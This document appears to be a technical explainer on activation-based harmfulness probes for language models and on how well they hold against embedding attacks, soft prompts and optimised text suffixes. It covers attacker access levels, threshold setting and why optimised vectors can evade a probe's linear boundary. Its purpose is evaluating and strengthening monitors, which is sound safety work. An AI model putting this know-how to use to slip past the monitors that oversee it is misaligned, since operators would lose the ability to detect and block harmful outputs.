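# Judging how well harmfulness probes hold against optimised embeddings, soft prompts and text suffixes

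## What a harmfulness probe reads and when it raises an alarm

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier attached to a large language model. It uses the numbers the model computes internally while processing a request or writing an answer to score how harmful that request or answer is. If the score passes a set threshold, the probe raises an alarm, and the operator can block the answer or send the exchange to a slower, more careful check.

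Developers add monitors like this because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw out answers the model was trained to withhold. A common monitor is a second language model that screens the conversation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that this adds about 25% to the cost when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, filters for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A probe costs almost nothing by comparison, but it is hard to know how well a probe works when somebody searches for an input that produces a harmful answer and also keeps the probe's score low. That depends a good deal on whether the person can feed the model ordinary text or the vectors into which the model converts text.

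### From text to activations

Before a language model processes a text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are mostly words and pieces of words. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) gives the sizes for a family of small open models. The smallest has a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens and vectors of 2,304 numbers, so its lookup table alone holds about 590 million numbers.

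The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 26 of them in the smallest Gemma 2 model. Each layer adds two things to the vectors it receives (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*): the output of attention, which mixes in information from other positions, and the output of a feedforward step, which works on each position separately. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model holds at one layer for one token position, so a prompt of 100 tokens gives this model 2,600 activations, or about six million numbers.

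In these models, the attention mask stops each token from attending to later ones, so the activation at the fortieth token depends only on the first forty tokens. Only activations late in a prompt can therefore carry information about the whole request. To generate text, the model converts the final-layer activation at the last position into probabilities for the next token, samples one, appends it and repeats.

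A model's activations seem to encode whether a request is harmful, and this information becomes easier to extract deeper in the network. *NeuroBreak* (2025) describes a separate probe for each layer, trained on 3,600 examples. Accuracy was lowest in the shallow layers, at 76%, and peaked at 93% in later ones. Probes differ in which layers they use. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared candidate layers in a Llama model and chose layer 31 of 80, while some later probes combine the activations of all layers into one vector.

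### The score and how a probe learns it

The simplest probe is linear. Write *h* for the activation, *w* for a vector of weights of the same length, and *b* for a single number, the offset. The score is

score = *w*·*h* + *b*

where the dot means: multiply each number in *h* by the matching weight and add up the products. Geometrically *w* is a direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. The points with a score of exactly zero form a flat boundary, with activations the probe counts as harmful on one side. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, draws out a consequence that matters for everything to do with evasion: movement of the activation at right angles to *w* leaves the score exactly where it was. An activation has thousands of dimensions and a linear probe measures one of them.

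To find *w* and *b*, a developer collects requests labelled harmful (*y* = 1) or benign (*y* = 0), runs them through the model and records the activations. The model's own weights stay fixed. A squashing function turns each score into a probability *p* between 0 and 1, namely *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and the training procedure looks for the *w* and *b* that make the average of the following loss as small as possible:

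loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The loss is largest for confident mistakes. A harmful example adds about 0.1 to the loss if the probe gives it *p* = 0.9, and 4.6 if the probe gives it *p* = 0.01. The gradient with respect to *w* is (*p* − *y*)*h*, so each training step moves *w* towards the activations of harmful examples that scored too low and away from those of benign examples that scored too high. The offset *b* shifts all scores up or down by the same amount.

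Fitting a probe can take little data. Tsatsos used 450 prompts, 200 unsafe and 250 safe, with *h* as the average activation over the last eight tokens. The vectors had between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers, so there were far more weights than examples. Many choices of *w* will then usually separate the training examples perfectly, and a penalty on large weights selects among them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used far more data, about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons.

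Tsatsos trained the probes on contrasting groups of prompts that share alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process and one about killing a person. On prompts of this kind, a random unsafe prompt outscored a random safe one with probability 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best classifier given only the text. On a second benchmark, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. This suggests that *w* partly picks up how dangerous a request sounds, so somebody trying to lower the score may only need to change how it sounds.

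A small neural network can replace the linear formula. In the compact version used in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the network multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset to each entry, sets negative results to zero, and takes a weighted sum of what remains. The boundary between harmful and benign can then curve, but there are more parameters to fit. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), attached to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, have 12.6 million parameters, which is under 0.2% of the model's total. A linear probe on one layer of that model has 4,097.

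### From token scores to an alarm

A prompt has many tokens but the operator needs one decision, so a pooling rule combines the token scores. Mean pooling averages the scores over all positions, and maximum pooling takes the highest one.

Suppose a probe gives the five tokens of a short harmful request the scores −2, −1, 0.5, 4 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the maximum is 4. To decide whether either value should raise an alarm, the operator needs a threshold based on benign traffic. The operator runs, say, 1,000 ordinary requests through the model, pools the scores of each request into one value, and sorts these values from high to low. If at most 1% of benign requests may trigger an alarm, the threshold is the eleventh-highest value, so that only ten requests lie above it, barring ties. The mean and the maximum need separate thresholds because the maximum of several scores is never lower than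 their mean. If the thresholds are 0.3 for the mean and 3.2 for the maximum, the harmful request triggers both alarms.

Two other inputs, with equally invented scores, pull the rules apart:

| Input | Mean (alarm above 0.3) | Maximum (alarm above 3.2) |
|---|---|---|
| The five-token harmful request | 0.5: alarm | 4: alarm |
| The same five tokens followed by 45 harmless ones scoring −1 each | −0.85: silent | 4: alarm |
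| A benign five-token question with one alarming word, scoring −2, −1.5, 3.6, −2 and −1.5 | −0.68: silent | 3.6: false alarm |

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that mean pooling does worse on long inputs, where the dangerous part may be a tiny fraction of the text and the rest outweighs it in the average. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) traced false alarms in probes for chemical and biological weapons to rules that rely on a few high-scoring tokens, since a biologist's harmless question contains the same technical terms as a dangerous one.

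Most rules now in use fall between the two. One averages scores within a sliding window and takes the highest average; *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) describes this with windows of 16 tokens. Attention pooling learns from the training data how much weight to give each position. He et al. average the eight highest-scoring windows, so that a high overall score requires high scores in several stretches of text. They report a gain of about 36% over strong earlier probes in recall at 1% false positives, which is the share of harmful cases a probe catches when its threshold lets at most 1% of benign cases trigger an alarm.

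McKenzie and colleagues' probes detect "high-stakes" conversations, a wider category than harmful ones. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their best probe caught only 43% of these conversations, while the best language-model monitor in the comparison caught 55%. Even 1% is high for a busy service, where a million harmless requests would produce ten thousand false alarms.

Thresholds also transfer poorly between benchmarks. Tsatsos set one that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first benchmark, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second. The new prompts scored lower even without an attack. A reported evasion rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and which benign traffic the operator used to set it.

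### Reading the prompt and reading the answer

Some probes use only the prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes of this kind for Google's model. They take one activation per prompt token from a middle layer of the network and can give a decision before the answer begins. This timing matters most for agents, which are models that act through software tools. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes probes that flag a malicious request before the agent acts.

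Other probes keep scoring as the model writes, using the new activations that each answer token produces. The probe in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) averages activations over the first few answer tokens, and if the resulting probability passes 0.5, the system stops the answer and substitutes a refusal. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) score the exchange throughout the answer. They smooth the scores with a running average so that one stray token does not trigger a refusal, and set the threshold so that the system would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot traffic.

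Training an answer-reading probe raises a problem that prompt-reading probes mostly avoid, because the labels apply to whole exchanges but the probe must give a score at each token. Two conversations may open with the same harmless paragraph before one turns to weapons chemistry and the other to homework. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards "undecided", although nothing in it is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* addresses this by weighting the loss towards positions where the probe already gives a high score, so the harmless opening adds little to the loss while a confident false alarm adds a lot.

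Scoring every token takes far less computation with a probe than with a separate model. The model already computes the activations to produce its answer, so the probe only adds a weighted sum. The same researchers estimate that a linear probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while one pass through a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many. The delay is also small. *AERIC* (2026) reports that a monitor running during generation increased average response time by 2.34% on 63 harmful prompts.

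This saving carries a risk because a probe takes its input from the model under attack. Anything that disturbs the model's activations also disturbs the probe's evidence, whereas a separate classifier has its own internal states that an attacker must influence separately. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might hold up worse than separate classifiers if attacked directly, but they had not tested this.

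### Three kinds of adversarial input

An *embedding attack* is an adversarial input made of vectors that need not match any token in the vocabulary. *MixAT* (2025), a paper on training models to resist attacks, defines a form in which the attacker adds a limited change to the embeddings of a request. The resulting vectors generally don't correspond to any text.

A *soft prompt* is a short sequence of learned vectors that is added to the embedded input and can be reused across many requests. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) used soft prompts harmlessly, to adapt a frozen model to a new task by putting the learned vectors in front of every input.

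A *hard-token attack* consists only of real tokens, whether or not a person could make sense of them. It may also have to satisfy a *fluency constraint*, which requires the added text to read like ordinary language. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) implements this by penalising text to which the language model assigns low probability.

Real tokens pass through the lookup table. Free vectors and soft prompts skip the table and enter just after it, and then all three follow the same path through the layers to the probe. Translating vectors back into tokens is unreliable. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that replacing each vector of a soft prompt with its nearest token produces gibberish and loses the whole benefit of the prompt. Defenders also work with free vectors, because they take less compute. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026)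 notes that generating text attacks during training often takes too much compute, and that perturbing embeddings is much more efficient. Researchers may therefore experiment with free vectors without believing that real attackers could use them.

An attack with any kind of input evades the probe only if the model gives a harmful answer and the probe's score stays below its threshold in the same attempt. Either is easy to achieve alone. A plain harmful request to a model with no refusal training will often get a harmful answer but also trigger the alarm. If a request is so distorted that the model no longer recognises what is being asked, the score may correctly stay below the threshold, because the answer isn't harmful. Kramár and colleagues faced this second problem when they had a language model rewrite attack prompts as stories. Some rewrites could have become harmless, so they used an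 automatic grader to check that the answer was harmful. When a probe reads answers, the attack must keep the score below the threshold throughout generation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues grade the complete answer for harm but count an attack as caught if the alarm is raised at any point during generation, even late. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

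## What access each kind of input requires

An evasion rate means little unless the reader knows what the attacker in the test could submit and what they could observe. One kind of access doesn't imply the other. Someone can download an open model and inspect all its weights and activations, yet be able to submit only text to a chat service that runs the same model. A customer of a service that accepts vectors may be able to submit any vector while knowing nothing about the probe.

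Finding an input can also require more access than using it. Lester and colleagues learn a soft prompt by backpropagating errors through the frozen model and adjusting only the prompt's vectors, which requires access to the model's weights. The finished prompt is small, with five vectors for their largest model (11 billion parameters) coming to 20,480 numbers. Anyone who can submit vectors to that model can use the prompt without holding the weights.

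### What the attacker can observe

Access to the model's weights is the most informative kind because it allows a person to compute gradients. A gradient shows how much a small change in each input number would raise or lower some output. Twenty free vectors in the smallest Gemma 2 model contain 46,080 numbers, and one backward pass through the network gives the effect of each on a probe's score. Without gradients, a person would have to change the numbers one at a time and rerun the model for each.

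That calculation also needs the probe's weights, *w* and *b*, which an operator can keep private even if the model is public. An outsider could train a substitute probe on the same model's activations with little data, since Tsatsos needed only 450 prompts to train one, but the substitute might not match the original closely. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge of this sort, such as knowing a model and its parameters but not the training data.

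Some services return the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. An attacker can use these to see how close the model came to answering when it refused, but they contain no direct information about the probe.

An attacker who can see a probe's score can tell which of two blocked inputs came closer to passing, but one who sees only that both were blocked cannot. NIST makes the same distinction for classifiers in general, separating score-based attacks from decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. Hiding the score gives limited protection. According to NIST, recent black-box techniques can evade classifiers with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. That figure comes from work on predictive models such as image classifiers, where the attacker does not also have to obtain a harmful answer, so it may not apply to probes.

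If the service replaces a blocked answer with a standard refusal, users cannot easily tell whether the probe triggered the block or the model refused on its own.

At the lowest level of access, the attacker learns nothing about the probe. The operator records alarms and reviews them later, and the attacker receives the answer whether or not the probe raises one. The attacker can see whether the answer is harmful, but not whether the probe flagged it.

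### Adaptive, black-box and no-box attackers

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack as adaptive if the attacker, while constructing it, queries some version of the monitor and uses the resulting score or decision to create or select the attack. A substitute that the attacker trained themselves counts as a version. Rewording a prompt after each refusal is not adaptive in this sense, however many rounds it takes, because the feedback comes from the model and not from the monitor.

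They then divide adaptive attackers by their access to the monitor in use. A *black-box* attacker can query it. A *no-box* attacker knows how the monitoring works but can't query the deployed monitor or learn its secrets, so they must search against a substitute and hope the result carries over. If the monitor is a fixed, public program, the substitute is an exact copy, and any input that passes the copy also passes the monitor. Aremu and colleagues therefore propose activation watermarking, which makes detection depend on a secret key.

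The terms can mislead, because most authors use "black-box" for access to the language model. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, a black-box attacker sees the model's responses, including refusals, and can adapt prompts to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also separates attackers who see output probabilities from those who don't. Aremu and colleagues use "no-box" only for access to the monitor, and their no-box attacker has unlimited black-box access to the deployed model and holds the weights of its base model.

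Defenders also differ in how much access they have. *SoK* classes monitoring internal representations as something only white-box defenders, who can see inside the model, can do. A company that builds its product on somebody else's text-only service doesn't receive the activations, so it cannot attach a probe.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the defence. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a defence that rewrites prompts, distinguishes attackers who don't know a defence exists, those who know one is active but not which rule it applies, and those who know the exact rule and can optimise against it. Its experiments use fixed attacks, so they test the defence only against the first group, and the paper doesn't claim robustness against the third. Many defence papers test the same way without stating this limitation.

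The value of such a test depends on which attackers the operator expects. Nasr and colleagues argue that only adaptive attackers with large computing budgets give a convincing test, and that a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in 24 hours. They deliberately leave aside how hard each defence is to break, which may matter a good deal to an operator because real attackers often use simpler methods. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing websites that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made by cropping, masking or blurring images without any optimisation. A test with fixed attacks covers attackers like these reasonably well, but it gives little evidence of how the probe would hold up against someone who studies it.

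### Where vectors can enter a model

In an ordinary chat service, the provider's server runs the tokeniser and looks up the embeddings. If a user pasted the 2,304 numbers of a vector into the chat box, the tokeniser would treat them as text, and the model would receive the embeddings of digits, decimal points and minus signs instead of the intended vector.

Some server software accepts vectors. The documentation page *Prompt Embedding Inputs* for vLLM, a widely used program that serves language models, describes an option that the operator must switch on. A request can then contain a grid of numbers, with one row per position and one column per entry in the model's embeddings. In a chat message, the vectors can stand between passages of text. The page warns operators to enable the option only for trusted users because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server; the warning doesn't concern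 jailbreaks.

NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* recommends sending embeddings instead of text to keep sensitive text away from the model server and to store embeddings that an application uses often. The user needs the model's embedding layer, or a compatible one, to produce meaningful vectors. NVIDIA also notes that the server may report zero prompt tokens for such a request, since it does not compute a token count from embeddings. A text classifier cannot screen these requests because they have no text prompt, but a probe still receives the model's activations. The probe may therefore have to do most of the screening in the only kind of hosted service where embedding attacks are possible.

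In NVIDIA's design, a proxy in front of the model server turns text into embeddings. If outside customers can send only text to the proxy, the operator can still store embeddings for reuse without letting those customers submit arbitrary vectors.

For each kind of input, the table shows what an attacker must have to submit it and, separately, what makes an effective one easier to find.

| Input | Access needed | Access that merely helps | Open weights | Hosted service that accepts vectors | Ordinary chat service |
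|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack | An entry point for vectors; the model's embedding layer or a compatible one | Gradients, output probabilities, probe scores, visible blocks | Possible | Possible | Not possible |
| Soft prompt | An entry point for vectors; a prompt learned on this model or a close relative | The same, plus example requests to learn from | Possible | Possible | Not possible |
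| Hard-token attack | A text box | Gradients from this model or a similar one, output probabilities, probe scores, visible blocks | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Hard-token attack under a fluency constraint | A text box | The same, plus a language model to judge fluency | Possible | Possible | Possible |

An attacker can submit an input without gradients, but they are nearly essential in practice for optimising free vectors, because tens of thousands of numbers are too many to adjust by trial and error. Gradients are less useful to an attacker limited to text. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based methods for text unreliable and generally recommend searching over text directly.

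A user who can enter only text may still have access to gradients. Aremu and colleagues point out that hosting companies commonly run openly released models such as Qwen and Kimi, whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious actors may also be able to use open models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones.

Text access also varies, because some services let the user write the first words of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) counts prefilling as a realistic attack on hosted models and names Anthropic's Claude family as one that allowed it. *SoK* excludes prefilling from its comparison. Studies of "text-only" attackers may therefore differ in whether they allow it.

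### Why vectors belong to one model

Each model learns its own embedding table together with the layers that process the vectors, so the seventeenth number in one model's embeddings has no fixed relation to the seventeenth number in another's. The vectors therefore cannot transfer directly between models, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) gives as a reason why researchers usually disregarded embedding attacks. Often the vectors do not fit another model at all because their lengths differ. The smallest Gemma 2 model uses vectors of 2,304 numbers, for example, and the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model uses 3,584.

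A soft prompt may not work on another model even if both models use vectors of the same size. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) moved soft prompts between BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that both use vectors of 768 numbers, and accuracy was around 0.1%. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) also found extremely poor transfer, except that prompts moved fairly well between a large model and a smaller one trained to imitate it. This is probably because the smaller model's embeddings started as copies of the larger one's.

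Newer results show some transfer between related models. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) learned soft prompts for finding objects in images and moved them to another version of the model. The moved vectors lost most of their value, but on 18 of 20 datasets they still worked better than the original model's written description of the prompt, by 2.3 points on average. An operator who adapts an open model and keeps its embedding table therefore can't count on the adaptation to disable vectors prepared on the original.

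Replacing optimised vectors with their nearest tokens removes nearly all their effect, so an attacker who finds a good embedding attack on an open model can make little use of it in a text-only chat service that runs the same model.

### Whether embedding attacks are a realistic threat

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, argue that embedding attacks are a practical threat. Hosted services mostly accept only natural language, but many harmful uses, such as producing disinformation, don't require a hosted service. People can run open models on consumer hardware, where they have complete access to weights and activations and aren't limited to text inputs. Beyer and colleagues call the same attacks impractical in the real world because most attackers can only send text to a model whose internals they can't see. Schwinn is an author of both papers, and they don't really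 conflict, since the first is about people who run the model themselves and the second is mainly about people who use a service.

The argument for open models does not apply to probes. Schwinn and colleagues were attacking refusal training, which is part of the model's weights and takes some effort to undo. A probe is separate from the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes external safeguards such as input and output filters as "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model. A probe is no harder to remove than a filter, because the user can skip the code that computes its score. Someone running the model on their own computer can submit any vector to it, but has no reason to search for one that evades the probe.

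For hosted services that accept vectors, embedding attacks are a direct threat. For services that accept only text, results from these attacks serve mostly as a stress test. NIST gives stress testing as the main reason to study white-box attacks, despite their very strong assumptions.

The case for such tests is that text search misses some bad behaviour. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. With Gemma 2's vocabulary, there are about 10^108 such strings. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, so the worst behaviour they find with text is only a lower bound on the worst that exists. Engineers design buildings to hold several times the expected load, and Che and colleagues want similar safety margins for language models.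 Every text is also a sequence of vectors, so an unrestricted search over vectors covers every text and many other inputs. If it finds a weakness that text attacks cannot reach today, a better text search may reach it later.

There is some evidence that models more vulnerable to embedding attacks are also more vulnerable to text attacks. Che and colleagues attacked 65 versions of a Llama model that developers had trained to forget hazardous biology. Text attacks tended to recover more of the knowledge from versions where embedding attacks also recovered more. Correlations were weaker for a private text attack from the UK AI Security Institute. An experiment on jailbreaks used only nine models, too few to establish a reliable link.

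Beyer and colleagues compared embedding attacks with a combination of six text attacks on 33 open models. The two sets of success rates correlated at 0.87, and an embedding attack took about 5 seconds per request, while the text attacks took almost 29 minutes. But sending the harmful request without an attack ranked models from different families at least as well. Its success rates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with those of the text attacks, versus at most 0.90 for embedding attacks. Neither study included a probe, so they are better evidence for using embedding attacks to compare models than for predictions about monitors.

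*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to train models against jailbreaks, reports that unrestricted embedding attacks essentially always succeeded against every method tested. Such attacks are not much use for comparing the methods. The usual remedy is to limit how far the vectors may move, but that would not have helped because the successful ones had hardly moved. Its experiments instead let the attacker change only some of the numbers in each vector, in one setting 112 out of 3,584.

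With any limit of this kind, however, the search no longer covers all texts. A paraphrase's embeddings can differ so much from the original request's that they lie outside the permitted region. *MixAT* trained a Llama 3 model to resist small changes to the embeddings of harmful requests. This cut the success rate of human-written jailbreaks from 82.5% to 5%, but an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 70% of requests, compared with 67.5% before the training. If a probe withstands a limited embedding attack, its operator still has to test it with rewritten text.

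## Why free vectors can reach internal states that text may not

A model converts each token of a text into a vector, and very few of the possible vector sequences correspond to a text. An attacker who can submit vectors directly can therefore submit the equivalent of any text, along with many inputs that no text produces. These extra inputs may or may not include one that works better against a probe than every text does, and if one exists, a search still has to find it.

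### Why a larger set of inputs cannot have a worse optimum

Suppose an attacker can fill 20 positions in a prompt and wants to minimise a loss *f*. Against a probe, *f* could be high whenever the answer is harmless or the probe's score is above its threshold. Let *F* be the set of fluent 20-token texts, *T* the set of all 20-token strings, and *V* the set of all sequences of 20 vectors. If we represent each string by its sequence of token embeddings, *F* is a subset of *T*, which is a subset of *V*.

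The best fluent text is still available to someone who may use any string, so that person can always match its loss and may be able to beat it. The same holds for someone who moves from strings to vectors. Hence

min *f* over *V* ≤ min *f* over *T* ≤ min *f* over *F*

Because *V* is infinite, the losses of its sequences may approach a lowest value without reaching it. The inequality then holds for that limit.

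The argument holds however the language model works and whatever *f* measures, but only if the vectors and the text fill the same number of positions in the same place. Twenty free vectors will not necessarily do better than 200 tokens of text. The vectors must also be unrestricted, because a search limited to small changes no longer includes every text.

If a text evades a probe, its embeddings do too, so if no sequence of 20 vectors evades the probe, no 20-token text in the same position does either. A failed search doesn't prove that no such sequence exists, because it tries only some sequences. A successful embedding attack doesn't show that any text would succeed.

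The inequalities also allow ties. If a plain sentence already achieves the lowest possible loss, neither odd strings nor free vectors can improve on it.

### Inputs fitted to one request and inputs shared across many

An attacker may look for a separate input for each request or for a single input that works on all of them. Write *f*₁(*s*) for the loss when input *s* accompanies request 1, *f*₂(*s*) for request 2, and so on. Here are invented losses for three suffixes, which are inputs placed after the request:

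| Suffix | Loss on request 1 | Loss on request 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Someone who needs one suffix for both requests will choose C, with a mean loss of 0.4. Someone who can choose again for each request will use A for the first and B for the second, and the mean falls to 0.15. In general, no shared input *s* can have a lower loss on request *i* than the best input for that request. Averaging over all *n* requests gives

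min over *s* of (1/*n*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ (1/*n*) Σ min over *s* of *f*ᵢ(*s*)

An embedding attack fitted to one request can do at least as well on that request as a soft prompt of the same length. But a shared soft prompt may do better or worse than a text suffix fitted to a single request, because the soft prompt is chosen from a larger set of inputs but has to work on every request. When a study compares soft prompts with text, the reader should check whether both were shared across requests or both were fitted to single requests.

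The inequality omits a practical advantage of sharing. An attacker can immediately try a shared input on a request that wasn't used in the search, while a fitted input requires a new search for each request.

### How large the search spaces are

With the sizes given in *Gemma 2*, 20 positions in the smallest model can hold either 20 × 2,304 = 46,080 free numbers or one of about 10^108 token strings. Choosing one token out of 256,128 takes about 18 bits, so a string of 20 takes about 359. At 16 bits per number, 20 vectors take 737,280 bits, roughly 2,050 times as many.

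A model may not be able to use all that capacity. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a frozen model can recover from a single free vector. The ceiling on the number of tokens is

(numbers per vector × bits per number) / log₂(vocabulary size)

For the smallest Gemma 2 model this comes to about 2,050 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues did not test Gemma, but they trained vectors for several other models, using a new vector for each text. They looked for the longest text on which the model predicted more than 99% of tokens correctly, given the vector and the correct preceding tokens. For Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, this was 1,568 tokens from one vector. A real token in that position, with everything else fixed, could have selected among at most 128,256 different outputs, one for each vocabulary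 entry.

Part of the 1,568-token figure reflects the model's ability to guess ordinary prose. On random words, where guessing helps little, the limit was 792 tokens. The one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 reached 512 tokens, below its theoretical ceiling of 1,931, and Pythia, an older model with 2.8 billion parameters, reached 128. The rest of the network evidently limits what a vector can do.

These experiments show that a free vector can control a model's output in far more detail than a token can, but not that the extra control helps against a probe. A search space may be thousands of times larger, measured in bits, and still contain no better solution.

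### States that no text produces exactly

If one input vector moves gradually from the embedding of "cat" to the embedding of "dog", the activations in later layers change continuously. Unless they stay constant, they pass through infinitely many values, whereas a model with a limited context window can receive only finitely many texts. So free vectors reach some activations that no text produces exactly. On a real computer, rounding makes the number of possible vector sequences finite too, but it is still vastly larger than the number of texts.

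Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a related result about activation steering, which adds a vector directly to the activations while the model runs. A common choice of vector is the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Under assumptions about the model's initial weights and how training changes them, the probability that any prompt produces exactly the steered activation is zero. Someone could choose the vector to match a particular prompt's activation at one position, but the two runs would then almost surely differ at the next position.

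Mishra and colleagues also tested this on three small models with a procedure that reconstructs a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. The procedure recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt on every model. When they instead took the token with the closest activation at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and it produced the unsteered answer.

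This matters less for probes than it may seem, because a text can evade one without an exact match. It only has to put the activations on the harmless side of the probe's boundary while the model still gives a harmful answer. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered activation, which would be more useful to know here.

Their theorem also doesn't cover free vectors at the input. Steering changes an inner layer directly, but an input vector must pass through all the earlier layers to get there. In a preliminary test, prefixes of up to 15 learned vectors also failed to reproduce the steered answers, though the search may have missed better prefixes. Results from steering may therefore overstate what an embedding attack can do, just as results from embedding attacks may overstate what text can do.

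Free vectors are also limited by what the frozen model has learned. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) summarises recent work on when learned prompts can teach a model a new task. Roughly, the task must be similar enough to those in the model's original training that the weights already contain what is needed to solve it. Optimising 20 vectors won't teach a model a dangerous procedure if its weights contain no information about it.

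### Why gradients suit vectors better than tokens

A search over free vectors can use the gradient directly. It changes all 46,080 numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then computes a new gradient and repeats. If the steps are small enough, each one lowers the loss until the gradient reaches zero.

Tokens don't allow small steps, because the nearest permitted alternative to one embedding is another row of the table, which may be far away. A search can still use the gradient to estimate the effect of a swap:

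estimated change in loss = *g* · (*e*_new − *e*_old)

Here *g* is the gradient at that position, and the two *e* terms are the embeddings of the new and old tokens. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two embeddings.

Suppose embeddings had only one number, the loss were *f*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)², and the vocabulary contained just two tokens, at 0 and 3. At 0 the loss is 1 and the gradient is −2. The formula predicts that moving to 3 will change the loss by −2 × 3 = −6, but the loss actually rises by 3, to 4. The gradient pointed in the right direction, but the jump went past the minimum at 1. A search with free numbers would stop near 1, where the loss is 0, while the best token has a loss of 1.

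Searches over tokens therefore have to run the model on candidate swaps to find their actual effect. Lester and colleagues say prompt tokens are chosen by manual or non-differentiable search. *RLPrompt* (2022), a paper on finding text prompts for ordinary language tasks, says that an early gradient-guided method worked in some cases with plenty of training data but had limited general use because of its "unstable approximations".

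### The best input and the input a search finds

The subset argument compares the best input in each set, but a search may find only a much worse one. A tester can be sure of having found the best text only when the set is small enough to try every text in it.

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict coin flips from coins of every possible bias. They then looked for a six-position prefix to prepare the network for one coin, which lands heads 20% of the time. With two tokens, heads and tails, there are only 2⁶ = 64 token prefixes, so they tried them all. The network predicted this coin better with a prefix of six learned vectors than with the best of the 64.

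An ideal predictor of coin flips suggests why text may not reach some states that free vectors can. After *k* heads in *n* flips, it puts the chance of heads at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A text prefix of six flips gives 0.125 with no heads and 0.25 with one, so it can't give exactly 0.2, and later flips keep moving the estimate. In this case, a much longer prefix removes most of the disadvantage. With 19 heads in 98 flips, the estimate is exactly 0.2 and the next flip barely changes it.

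Each free vector also had 128 numbers to adjust, because the network converts every coin flip into a vector of that length. Genewein and colleagues also tried learning just two numbers per position, one for heads and one for tails, which the network then converted in the same way. These inputs could take values between and beyond the tokens, but they didn't produce the best possible predictions. The free vectors evidently benefited from being able to vary in all 128 dimensions, as well as from not being limited to tokens.

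Even a prefix of 128-number vectors could not adapt the network optimally to a mixture of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, although changing the network's weights could. These networks are tiny and the task is artificial, so we can't infer much about a chat model from the size of the gap. The experiment does show that free vectors can beat even the best text, not just text found by a poor search.

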